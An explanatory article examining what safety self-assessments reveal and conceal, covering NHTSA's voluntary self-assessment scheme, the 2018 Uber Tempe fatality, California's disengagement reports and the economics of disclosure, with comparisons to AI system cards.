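# What safety self-assessments by self-driving car and AI companies have revealed and concealed

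## What a safety self-assessment is and when it can be informative

A safety self-assessment is a company's own published account of how safe its product is. Self-driving car companies and developers of the most capable AI models both publish them. The public relies heavily on these accounts because the companies hold most of the evidence. Self-driving car companies have the driving logs, and AI companies have the models themselves, which outsiders often cannot examine until release.

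### Two industries that report on themselves

"Self-driving" can refer to different degrees of automation, which SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 0 a human does all the driving, perhaps with the help of warnings or emergency braking. At Level 1 the car handles either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, but a human must watch the road the whole time. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the driving, including watching the road, and engineers call it an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 system may still ask a human to take over. A Level 4 system doesn't need a human to take over within its stated conditions (one city in fair weather, say), because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Level 5 would drive anywhere a person could. The line between Levels 2 and 3 matters for disclosure. *Automated Driving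 Systems*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, limits its guidance on self-assessments to Levels 3 to 5, so a car with advanced driver assistance can fall outside the scheme.

A company usually tests an ADS on public roads first with a safety driver, an employee at the wheel who takes over when something goes wrong, and only later with nobody at the wheel. Rules California adopted on 28 April 2026 make that order compulsory, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. The events to report change from takeovers to crashes, stalls and blocked streets once there is no safety driver. The new rules accordingly set different reporting duties depending on the type of permit and whether the vehicle needs a driver, according to the law firm Covington's *California's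 New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The nearest equivalent in AI is the system card (some companies say model card), which describes a model's capabilities, the tests it went through and its safeguards, and is usually published along with the model. Before releasing a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do, its developer typically tests how well it writes software, whether it would give real help to someone building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, and whether it deceives its users. The developer chooses most of the tests, decides how hard to push the model in each, and writes up the results. Many developers have also written safety frameworks, in which they promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold.

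A self-driving car crash leaves a damaged car, witnesses and often a police report, but when an AI model gives someone dangerous help, the only record may be a log on the developer's own servers.

### Four questions behind the word "voluntary"

These disclosures differ in whether the company has to report, who defines what it counts, whether anyone checks the report, and what happens if the report is false or incomplete. People tend to sort them into voluntary and compulsory, which treats these separate questions as one.

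Since 2017, US federal guidance has invited ADS companies to publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA). NHTSA lists 12 safety elements for a company to consider, from cybersecurity to crashworthiness, but there is no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism, and a company needs no federal approval before it tests or deploys. NHTSA keeps an online index of VSSAs, which it calls a "pointer system" to the companies' own documents. It also keeps its full powers over defects and recalls, but these apply to dangerous cars and do little about a VSSA that makes a dangerous car look safer than it is.

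California required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to file disengagement reports every year, but it left much of the counting to them. The state's definition of a disengagement depended partly on whether safe operation had required the driver to take over, and each company judged that from its own logs. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped the requirement in its 2026 rules because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it had not provided "meaningful safety insights".

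Sorted by the four questions, the main disclosures in the two industries look like this:

| Disclosure | Must the company report? | Who defines what counts? | Does anyone check? | What if it is false or incomplete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment | No | The company, under 12 federal headings | No federal approval | No specific penalty; recall powers cover the vehicle |
| California disengagement reports | Yes, for road testing | The state, but the company applied the definition | The state published the figures; the company held the logs | The state could act against the testing permit |
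| Federal crash reports (Standing General Order) | Yes | NHTSA | NHTSA can ask for more and investigate | Civil penalties |
| Company crash rates | No | The company | Outsiders, as far as the data allow | General law on deceptive claims |
| System cards | At first no; new laws now require some of the content | Mostly the company | Sometimes outside testers, usually by invitation | General law, plus penalties where a new law applies |
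| Reports under AI disclosure laws | Yes, for the developers each law covers | The law defines incidents; companies write their own frameworks | Varies by law | Penalties, which vary by law |

Cruise, a robotaxi company, gave regulators an incomplete account of an October 2023 crash. This case relates mostly to the last column.

### Why silence ought to give a company away

Economists have argued that sellers should rarely need to be forced to disclose what they know about their products. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven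 would have written seven. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller foresees this and so prints the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who may conceal facts but not misstate them, provided the customer can detect that something is missing.

The same reasoning applies to a market with many firms, where economists call it unravelling. Suppose that quality runs evenly from 0 to 100, and that buyers begin by assuming that a silent firm is average, at 50. Every firm above 50 now loses by its silence and discloses. The firms still silent run from 0 to 50 and average 25, so those above 25 disclose as well. The average of the silent falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and after six rounds it is below 1. More generally, if every firm below some level *T* stays silent, buyers value the silent at *T*/2, and a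 firm just under *T* would do better to speak. Only at *T* = 0 does nobody want to move. (The rounds are steps in an argument. Buyers and firms who reason well should arrive at the end straight away.)

If this held for cars and AI models, a government would only need to ban lying, and the public could assume that any number a company left out was the worst possible one.

### Where the argument breaks down

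*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, identifies eight assumptions behind unravelling and reports that it often does not happen in practice. Several of these assumptions look shaky for safety self-assessments.

Grossman's argument first requires that buyers can verify what the seller claims. He contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can check, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. Much safety writing is closer to the boast. A company's statement that it validates its software rigorously is nearly impossible to disprove. Numbers are better, but a count must come with its exposure, the amount of activity behind it, because three crashes in a thousand miles is a very different record from three in a million. The argument also requires some later event that rewards sellers according to their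 true quality. But serious crashes are so rare that a small test fleet with mediocre software might go years without one.

Outsiders must also know that the evidence exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not damage the business. One answer, which Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out formally, is that some managers have nothing to disclose and no way to prove it. A firm with bad news can then hide among the firms with no news. Let *p* be the share of firms without evidence, and *T* the quality below which informed firms keep quiet. On the 0 to 100 scale, Smith's condition for *T* becomes

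*p*(50 − *T*) = (1 − *p*)*T*²/200.

The left side is what a firm at the threshold gains from being mistaken for a firm of average quality that has no evidence, and the right side is what it loses from being grouped with silent firms worse than itself. If 20% of firms have no evidence, *T* is about 31, and more than half of the silent firms have evidence and are withholding it. Even if only 5% have none, *T* is still about 18, so a small share of firms without evidence lets many others hide bad results.

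A self-driving car company with a test fleet can't plausibly claim not to know how often it crashed. An AI developer can much more plausibly lack evidence about its model's dangers, which makes its silence harder to interpret. When a system card doesn't say whether a model could help a novice grow a pathogen, the developer may have run no such test, may have disliked the result, or may have tested with so little elicitation (the effort made to bring out what a model can do) that the result means nothing. A company can also choose not to collect evidence. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work showing that a duty to disclose can discourage sellers from gathering information. For example, a drug company that must publish every study of side effects may run fewer studies. A law that compels companies to publish results without compelling them to test could likewise discourage testing.

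People also have to notice when a company stays silent and think worse of it for that. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this in a laboratory with 324 people. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or said nothing, and a receiver then guessed it. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate. Around 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it. Contrary to the theory, most senders with a 2 hid it, and they earned more by doing so because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. Over 45 rounds, play settled into the predicted pattern only in the sessions where participants learned the true number after every round. An experiment with small numbers and small stakes provides little evidence of how large the effect is among regulators or investors. Still, the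 public's position resembles the sessions without feedback, because nobody routinely announces afterwards what a company left out.

It can also be hard to notice that a company has not published a self-assessment. NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index listed 26 companies in August 2026. Tesla was not among them, but the index does not list companies that published nothing, so a reader would notice only by looking for Tesla.

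The more innocent explanation for silence is the cost of disclosure. If disclosing costs a firm the equivalent of 10 points of quality, the same arithmetic has every firm below 20 staying silent. Cost seems a weak excuse for not publishing a VSSA, since NHTSA estimates the work at about 600 hours, which is little for a company that runs a fleet, and the guidance lets companies leave out proprietary details. Yet NHTSA's paperwork for renewing the scheme, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2025), cut the expected number of responses from 20 to 4. Lost demand may be a bigger deterrent. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to discuss long-term harm, even if some brands were less harmful, because the subject reduced demand for the whole industry. An AI developer with the safest model on the market might be similarly reluctant to publish what harm people could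 do with it.

The theory also assumes that the audience consists of buyers who will pay for quality. Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but a cyclist next to it has made no such choice and can't respond to the company's failure to disclose safety information by switching to a competitor.

Companies more often publish at length but leave things out, which is a harder problem than total silence. Milgrom showed that when a customer can take in only a few of many facts, a salesman can report just the most favourable ones, even if the customer is thoroughly sceptical. Suppose a developer has 40 test results and readers will absorb five. The developer leads with the best five, and readers can infer only that the other 35 were no better than the worst of those, so the rest could be anything from nearly as good to very poor.

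### Four tests of a disclosure

Readers can therefore learn a great deal or almost nothing from a self-assessment, whether or not a law requires it. Four tests help them judge how informative one is.

A self-assessment is informative only if a careless company would be more likely than a careful one to get a bad result. Milgrom calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the true quality, and a neutral signal should not change anyone's beliefs. For example, if 90% of careful companies and 90% of careless ones would publish the same polished document, a reader who thought a company equally likely to be careful or careless should still think so after reading it. But if 90% of careful companies and only 30% of careless ones would stay under a given crash rate, the same reader should think a company that stays under it is three times as likely to be careful as careless.

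An outsider can check a self-assessment only with raw data, an independent record such as police reports, or an auditor who has access to the company. A third party's check may still be unreliable. Dranove and Jin describe smog inspectors who have reason to pass failing cars because a reputation for easy passes brings in customers. An outside tester whom an AI developer picks and pays could face a similar temptation.

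A disclosure that identified a weakness before it caused harm was informative. But the warning has to be specific, because a document that lists every conceivable hazard will include whatever happens later. Also, one rare accident that nobody foresaw is poor evidence against an otherwise candid report.

One test of a self-assessment is whether anyone acted on it. A regulator might restrict a fleet, a customer might choose another company, or the company itself might delay a release. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that the state's new rules let it limit a fleet's size, location and speed. In November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo's robotaxis from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents, according to Kelety (2026), *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.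 The ban counts as acting on a self-assessment only if Waymo's own reports helped bring it about. Companies also have more reason to manage a number once it can hurt them. Hospital report cards gave some hospitals a reason to avoid the sickest patients, according to Dranove and Jin. Similarly, a self-driving company that expects the state to judge it on takeovers per mile could improve its rate by driving on easier roads.

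## Voluntary safety self-assessments for automated vehicles, and the fatal Uber crash

The Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA) replaced a stricter plan from a year earlier. NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, published in September 2016, described a letter on 15 areas of safety, which each company would send to the agency's chief counsel. A company official would mark each area "meets", "does not meet" or "not applicable", then sign and date the answer. NHTSA expected the letter at least four months before a new automated feature went onto public roads, and a new letter after any significant update, such as one that let the car drive faster or on new types of road. Companies could decline, but NHTSA wrote that a later rule might make the letters compulsory. In written testimony in March 2017, NHTSA (2017) still called the letters its mechanism for building public trust.

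Six months later NHTSA replaced the policy with the guidance still in use. The 15 areas became 12 elements: system safety, the conditions in which the car is meant to drive, detection of and response to objects and events, fallback to a safe state, validation methods, the human-machine interface, cybersecurity, crashworthiness, behaviour after a crash, data recording, consumer education and training, and compliance with the law. NHTSA dropped privacy, ethics and vehicle registration from the list. It also dropped the four-month wait, the signatures, and a separate assessment that the 2016 policy had planned for Level 2 driver assistance.

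Perhaps the biggest loss in the 2017 guidance was the answer "does not meet". For each element, the guidance lets a company acknowledge either that it considered the element during development or that the element does not apply. A company that considered cybersecurity but handled it badly can truthfully give the same answer as one that handled it well, which makes the answer close to what Milgrom calls a neutral signal. A company could also have given a false or generous answer in 2016, but a named official would have had to sign it.

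Companies also choose the form of their self-assessments, as NHTSA (2018) set "no stipulations regarding format or publication" and treated sending the agency a copy as a courtesy. The one worked example, NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template*, covers only crashworthiness, for an imaginary driverless car with four seats and two large doors. It suggests summarizing the crash simulations, physical tests and benchmarks, but does not mention the results. NHTSA publishes no evaluation of the finished documents. The agency also strongly encouraged states not to write the guidance into their laws.

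### What a reader can check

Outsiders can check only some of the statements in VSSAs. Motional (2021), a self-driving car developer, wrote that people trusted it because of its "relentless focus on safety", which nobody outside the company can test. It also wrote that it had made its nuScenes driving data freely available to researchers, which anyone can confirm, but the dataset does not show how often Motional's cars make mistakes.

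Validation methods and data recording should be the most useful elements for an outsider, because they cover how a company knows that its system works and what evidence will exist if it fails. For validation, NHTSA suggests testing normal driving, crash avoidance and fallback through some mix of simulation, test tracks and public roads. Either the company or an independent tester may run the tests. For data recording, NHTSA asks companies to document how they will collect enough data to establish the cause of any crash, including whether the human or the system was driving.

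A company can meet the guidance with one sentence per element acknowledging that it considered that element. Readers cannot learn from this which tests the company ran, what counted as passing, or what the car records. Two of the companies that NHTSA counted as participants in 2025 had only a webpage, not a structured document.

Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), published one of the more detailed reports in November 2018. Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed it in *Uber ATG Safety Report* (2018) and called Uber's documents "perhaps the most thorough set of safety reports yet". The report described validation in enough detail for an expert to find fault with it. A diagram of Uber's software process showed engineers fixing bugs found in testing, but had no boxes for requirements, architecture or design. Koopman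 knew of no field in which bug-fixing alone produces acceptably safe life-critical software. One box read "peer review", but the report didn't explain what kind of review it was or whether it covered all the code. Uber explained how its cars used perception, meaning the recognition of objects around them, but not how it would validate perception beyond road testing and perhaps some simulation.

Uber's report gave readers enough detail to judge its safety plan, far more than a bare acknowledgement would have, but not enough to judge the safety of the car itself. Koopman found the system safety section mostly aspirational, and could not tell how Uber would prove its cars safe except by driving them until failures seemed rare enough.

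Detail in a self-assessment is less helpful for data recording. If a company listed every signal its cars store, a reader could notice a gap in the list but could not confirm that the recorder works, that the company keeps the files, or that anyone looks at them. An investigator with legal powers can check these things, usually after a crash.

### Who took part

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates crashes but cannot regulate, counted 16 published self-assessments in November 2019. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) compared this with the 62 permits that California had issued for testing with a safety driver. That suggests a participation rate of roughly one in four, but the comparison is imprecise because the permit count dates from January 2019 and a company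 could publish a self-assessment without testing in California.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice published that February, gives a larger count. NHTSA combined its own VSSA index with California's permit lists and the names of companies that had filed federal crash reports, then removed companies no longer operating in the United States. Of the 59 that remained, 27 had published a VSSA at some point. Excluding the two companies with only a webpage and four whose links no longer worked, 21 of the 59, or 36%, had a dated report behind a working link. The 2019 and 2025 counts use different denominators, so they do not show that participation rose from 26% to 46%.

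Before the scheme's 2021 renewal, NHTSA had allowed for 60 responses a year, but it received an average of about three a year over the scheme's first seven years.

NHTSA's August 2026 index had 26 live entries and also listed nine companies whose links the agency had removed as inactive, including Uber, Lyft, Argo AI and TuSimple. Tesla was on neither list. The abandoned assessment for Level 2 systems would have covered its Autopilot, and the guidance applies to a Tesla that drives without human supervision as it does to any other ADS. Toyota was also on neither list, although Bloomberg News' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* had named it in August 2020 as one of 23 companies with a public self-assessment. The nine removed entries may therefore not account for every report that has disappeared.

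The index also does not reliably show which companies have updated their VSSAs. In its 2025 notice, NHTSA said it was not aware that any of the 27 companies had updated its full VSSA. Yet Uber filed a new version in August 2020, which its head of safety, Nat Beuse, called a "complete update", and Beuse told Bloomberg News that a handful of companies had updated theirs. Uber was most likely not one of the 27, since another developer had bought its self-driving division and NHTSA had screened out companies that no longer operated. NHTSA did not name the 27, so this is an inference.

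Waymo published *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2017) in October of that year and issued a new edition under the same title in September 2020 (Waymo, 2020). NHTSA's table of publication dates has no row for 2017. Waymo still operates, so a company closure can't explain the omission, but the agency may have recorded only the later edition. Readers who want to know what a company changed, or quietly dropped, have to find the old version outside NHTSA's index.

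### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. A safety driver was at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead and the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and switched between the two several times before temporarily classifying her as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It predicted that she would stay still or travel along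 the next lane. It did not predict that she would be directly in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

The car still did not brake. Uber had programmed it to wait for one second in an emergency while the software checked that the hazard was real or the human took over, so that false alarms would not make it brake violently. The driver got no alert during that second. After it, the system would brake hard only if braking could still prevent the collision, and by then it could not. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before the impact, and was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

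The safety driver had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers, and failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

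Uber had removed several protections before the crash. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. When the British firm Thatcham Research restaged the crash on a closed course with a standard Volvo of the same model, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no manager dedicated to the risks of road testing and no formal safety plan.

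The company also had reason to know about its drivers' phone use. A camera in each car filmed the driver. Supervisors rarely watched the video, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine.

### What the 12 elements would have asked

Uber had not published a VSSA when the crash happened, six months after NHTSA invited companies to do so. There is therefore no Uber VSSA from before the crash to check for warnings. But comparing the investigators' findings with the guidance can suggest what a truthful report by Uber might have revealed.

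| What the NTSB found | Nearest elements in the guidance | What NHTSA asked companies to address | Would a truthful answer have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan | System safety | A sound design process, including a hazard analysis and risk assessment | Only if Uber had volunteered it; no element covers how a company organises safety |
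| One operator instead of two, with little supervision | Human-machine interface; fallback | Whether to monitor the driver's attention; how fallback allows for inattentive drivers | Partly; Uber could have pointed to its cameras without saying how rarely anyone watched the video |
| A one-second delay before emergency braking, and no hard braking just to soften a crash | Object and event detection and response; validation methods | A documented process for testing crash avoidance | Only if Uber had described its braking rules; NHTSA set no minimum performance |
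| No expectation that pedestrians would cross midblock | Object and event detection and response | Response to pedestrians and to foreseeable situations | Not necessarily; "our system detects pedestrians" would have been true |
| Volvo's emergency braking switched off | System safety | Backup systems and strategies for malfunctions | Only if Uber had listed what it removed as well as what it added |

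The pedestrian finding shows how a company could satisfy the guidance and still mislead its readers. Uber's software could detect and identify pedestrians, but it could not assign the goal of crossing the road to someone outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by tracking the person's movement while consistently classifying them as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its drivers had encountered people crossing midblock, and the company trained them to expect it. Arizona officials would have learned something important from a VSSA with a short list of situations that the system handled badly. NHTSA did not ask for such a list, though it did suggest that companies teach consumers their systems' limits.

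Uber would have done well on data recording. It gave investigators what the NTSB called a comprehensive dataset, which showed how the software classified Herzberg at each moment. But NHTSA's element is mainly about storing evidence for reconstructing crashes. Uber already had video from earlier trips like the footage that showed the driver looking at a phone, and checking it regularly might have led the company to bring back the second operator. A reader comparing VSSAs on this element would probably have rated Uber highly without learning anything about the most important risk, an inattentive operator.

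The guidance still had some value here. It told companies to allow for inattentive human drivers in their fallback plans. Uber's design failed to do that, because it relied on the driver to act in an emergency without alerting them to it. Under the 2016 policy, an Uber official would have had to choose between "meets" and "does not meet" for that area, and someone in the company might have hesitated before signing.

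### What Uber disclosed afterwards

Uber published its first VSSA on 2 November 2018, seven and a half months after the crash and seven weeks before it resumed automated testing on public roads. It released an outside review of its safety culture at the same time. According to Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics*, the reviewers' recommendations included a safety management system, a company-wide procedure for finding and controlling risks.

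The documents were frank in places. A blog post, *Notes on Uber's "Please take us back" safety plan*, described most of the material as a general introduction to building a self-driving car, but noted that Uber admitted it was wrong to go down to one safety driver and explained how it was now screening applicants. Koopman praised Uber's detailed account of its drivers' roles and training, but also asked for figures on how often drivers got distracted and regular report cards on whether Uber was keeping its promises. Uber's safety while testing depended on attentive drivers, and without those figures the public could not tell whether drivers were paying attention unless there was another crash.

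Koopman also argued that a fatal crash should be unlikely in any reasonable test programme, because even an average human driver would be unlikely to have one over the miles a small fleet covers. A lack of deaths therefore does not show that a test fleet is safe.

Before Uber went back on the road, according to the NTSB, it put two people in each car again, left Volvo's emergency braking on, ended the one-second delay, programmed the software to account for people crossing midblock, and created a separate safety department. At first it drove only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Uber also simulated the Tempe crash with a later version of its software, and reported that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. These changes followed a death, two reviews and a federal investigation, so the VSSA deserves little credit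 for them. Uber mostly used it to tell the public about decisions it had already made for other reasons.

Uber went further in its 2020 update, releasing a framework for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It also set up an outside advisory board. In 2018, Koopman had asked for a public version of the safety case and for someone to track whether Uber kept its promise of a board. But a framework only outlines the argument, without supplying the evidence for it. After Uber sold its self-driving division, NHTSA removed the VSSA link from its index.

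### The dispute over compulsory reports

The NTSB concluded from the crash that voluntary self-assessment was not working. The reports varied widely in detail and in the subjects they covered, which the board blamed on the voluntary nature of the scheme, the cursory guidance and the lack of any assessment of the results. It recommended that NHTSA require a self-assessment from any company testing, or intending to test, an automated driving system on public roads (H-19-47). It also recommended that NHTSA evaluate the reports continuously and decide whether each company had adequate safeguards, including ways of keeping safety drivers attentive (H-19-48).

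The board accepted that there was no standard measure of how well an ADS perceives its surroundings, and took this as a reason for review. If no single test can show that a car is ready, someone has to review the company's whole plan and judge whether human supervision, backup systems and limits on speed make up for what the software can't yet do. The board also thought NHTSA's judgement would help states, many of which had no testing rules of their own.

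NHTSA declined in March 2020, saying it knew of no consensus among developers about how to evaluate the information for safety (NHTSA, 2020). It called its voluntary approach "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, promised to reconsider once there was more agreement, and asked the NTSB to record its reply as acceptable.

The lack of agreed criteria is a fair objection to H-19-48. An agency that approves a plan without knowing how to judge it may give the public false confidence, and companies might learn to write whatever gets approved. The objection to H-19-47 is much weaker, since NHTSA could have collected the reports without grading them. Compulsory reports would have covered the more than half of the industry that had stayed silent, and let outsiders compare companies on the same questions. The reports might still have been uninformative, because a company that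 must write something under "validation methods" can write very little, and the 2017 guidance would have allowed that. The two recommendations make most sense together, because a reviewer can send back an empty answer.

Safety advocates doubted that the voluntary reports were worth much and compared them to slick marketing brochures, according to Bloomberg News. The NTSB became more critical of the reports. *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, its later summary of its work on automated vehicles, describes them as having "a very limited benefit" and says many lack meaningful safety or technical information.

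The question came up again when NHTSA had to renew its permission to collect the reports. The NHTSA notice of February 2025 records two substantial comments. Jennifer Homendy, then the NTSB chair, supported the renewal but called a simple extension "insufficient" and repeated the two recommendations, which were still open. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, wanted each company to say how and where it would publish data on its crashes and exposure, separately from what California or the federal crash reporting order required. Of all the proposed changes, this one would have done the most to make VSSAs checkable, because researchers could have compared each company's safety claims with its record. It would not have required NHTSA to judge any company's engineering.

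NHTSA thanked both but left the contents unchanged, reasoning that the VSSA follows the 2017 guidance and that revising the guidance was outside the scope of the paperwork renewal. This is procedurally correct, but it does not explain why the guidance should stay the same. In 2017 NHTSA had said it planned to update the guidance regularly. The current approval runs until 30 April 2028, more than ten years after NHTSA settled on the 12 elements.

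### Pennsylvania's review

Pennsylvania tried something similar to H-19-48 at the state level. Its Department of Transportation published testing guidance in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. A company applying for a permit to test with a safety driver had to confirm that it met listed safety criteria. It also had to submit either its VSSA or a plan, on the state's terms, for reducing the risks. The state asked how the company would deal with tired or inattentive drivers and what would happen if the system disengaged. For tests above 25 mph, it asked for a second person in the front of the car or extra training for a lone driver. Uber had tested at up to 45 mph in Tempe with one person in the car, and Arizona had required no application.

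Officials reviewed the applications and required all six companies to supply more documents or explanations before they got a permit, including the two that had sent in a VSSA. The extra questions may have concerned other parts of the application, so this does not prove that both VSSAs were inadequate. It does show that a state agency could find gaps in companies' safety plans in 2018 and 2019, when NHTSA saw no agreed way to evaluate them. Officials could ask how a company kept its drivers awake, for example, without a universal measure of ADS safety.

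The permit was itself voluntary, but every company testing in Pennsylvania applied, and the department told the NTSB that companies valued its approval. Pennsylvania therefore got full participation and a real review without a legal duty to report, though only six companies were involved, and each probably wanted to stay on good terms with the state. The NTSB doubted that this would work everywhere and recommended that other states make applications mandatory. It also noted that no comprehensive study had tested whether any state's rules made testing safer. California, which already required permits, has since gone further on paper by requiring a safety case.

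Uber was one of the six. It returned to Pittsburgh's streets in December 2018 with a reviewed permit and two people in every car, one more than Pennsylvania required at 25 mph.

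## California's disengagement reports, 2015 to 2026

California required companies to report on their testing and to include numbers, whereas NHTSA's safety self-assessments were voluntary. From September 2014, any company with a permit to test self-driving cars on the state's public roads had to keep records of its disengagements and send the DMV a summary by 1 January each year. The summary listed the miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month. For each disengagement, it gave the type of road, who or what initiated it, and a plain-language description of the cause. The DMV published the reports, and the press ranked companies by how far their cars drove between disengagements.

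Unlike most VSSAs, the reports therefore gave a count of unwelcome events along with the number of miles driven. The mileage was fairly reliable, but the count was less so because each company decided which events to include.

### What counted as a disengagement

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode either because "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or because safe operation required the test driver to switch it off "and take immediate manual control of the vehicle". For cars with no driver, a deactivation counted if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

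A company didn't have to report a driver taking over to park at the end of a shift, but other cases were less clear. If a car couldn't identify an object ahead and handed control back, as designed, one company might call that a failure and another might say the system had worked properly. If a truck drifted towards the car's lane and the driver grabbed the wheel, whether safe operation required this depended on what the car would have done otherwise, which nobody got to see. According to The Robot Report, critics thought the definition of a disengagement was vague enough to let companies avoid reporting certain events.

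Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo in 2016, explained in its first report, dated December 2015, why it left out most disengagements. Its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, and it considered most of these disengagements routine. Google told its drivers to take over whenever they had any doubt, or to smooth the ride. It reasoned that the law covered only takeovers required for safe operation. It also cited the DMV's explanation that its definition of a disengagement was meant to spare companies from reporting every routine one.

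Google's engineers judged how much a takeover mattered by replaying it in a simulator, which predicted what the car and nearby road users would have done if the driver had not intervened. Over about 424,000 miles, Google reported 272 detected failures and 69 takeovers needed for safe operation. The simulator predicted that the car would have hit something in 13 of the 69.

This was a reasonable way to apply the definition, and Google's count included 56 takeovers with no predicted collision. But outsiders could not examine the simulator or the thousands of events Google left out. The replays depend on assumptions about how other people would have reacted, such as whether a cyclist would have braked or swerved, and a slightly optimistic assumption can make a near miss look routine. The DMV tried to stop this filtering in its 2025 draft rules, which would have required companies to report disengagements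 "irrespective of the results of simulations that predict the likelihood of crashes".

If a company's method stays the same, its figures can at least be compared from year to year. In 2016 Waymo reported 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, or about one every 5,100 miles, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. In a later post, Waymo gave its rate as one every 5,595 miles in 2017 and one every 11,017 in 2018, and took the fall as a sign that its cars were getting better at handling varied situations. It also wrote that disengagements in new territory were "actually a good thing", because they revealed problems to fix. Both readings are plausible, but together they meant that Waymo could present either a fall or a rise in the rate as progress, so readers needed to know how hard the driving was before they could learn much from the trend.

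### Apple's two counts

Apple's 2018 figures show how much a company's threshold could matter. Automotive Fleet reported that Apple had the worst rate of any developer, at 871.65 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or one every 1.1 miles. Waymo had the best, at 0.09 per 1,000 miles, so Apple's reported rate was nearly 10,000 times Waymo's.

The full filing revealed that Apple had changed its method partway through the year. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* gives the figures for each period:

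| Period | Miles in autonomous mode | Disengagements reported | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | 24,604 | 76,557 (40,198 by drivers, 36,359 by software) | About 3 per mile |
| From July 2018 | 56,135 | 28 "important" ones | One every 2,005 miles |

From July, Apple reported only disengagements that might have prevented a safety-related event or a traffic violation. It told the DMV that its earlier reporting had been "over-inclusive", according to AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV*. The reported rate fell by a factor of more than 6,000. Apple's software may have improved that summer, but nearly all of the drop must have come from the new threshold.

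The widely quoted figure of one disengagement every 1.1 miles is an average over two periods in which Apple counted disengagements differently. During the state's reporting year, which ran from December to November, Apple counted nearly everything for about seven months and almost nothing for the other five. Waymo used a third definition, so the two companies' rates did not measure the same thing.

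Apple had a fair case for leaving many of the driver takeovers out of its disengagement reports, because they were precautions that California's definition arguably did not cover. Its drivers had to take control whenever the car met something beyond its abilities, including emergency vehicles, construction zones and unexpected objects in the road.

The software disengagements are harder to excuse. They included cases in which the car could not track an object well enough, could not work out a path, or had a communication failure. At least some of these look like detected failures of the technology, which the law required companies to report even if no danger would have followed. Apple's new threshold seems to have added a condition that was not in the law. Apple's letter mentioned an attached report on its methods, but that report was not public, so outsiders could not check how Apple had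 arrived at 28.

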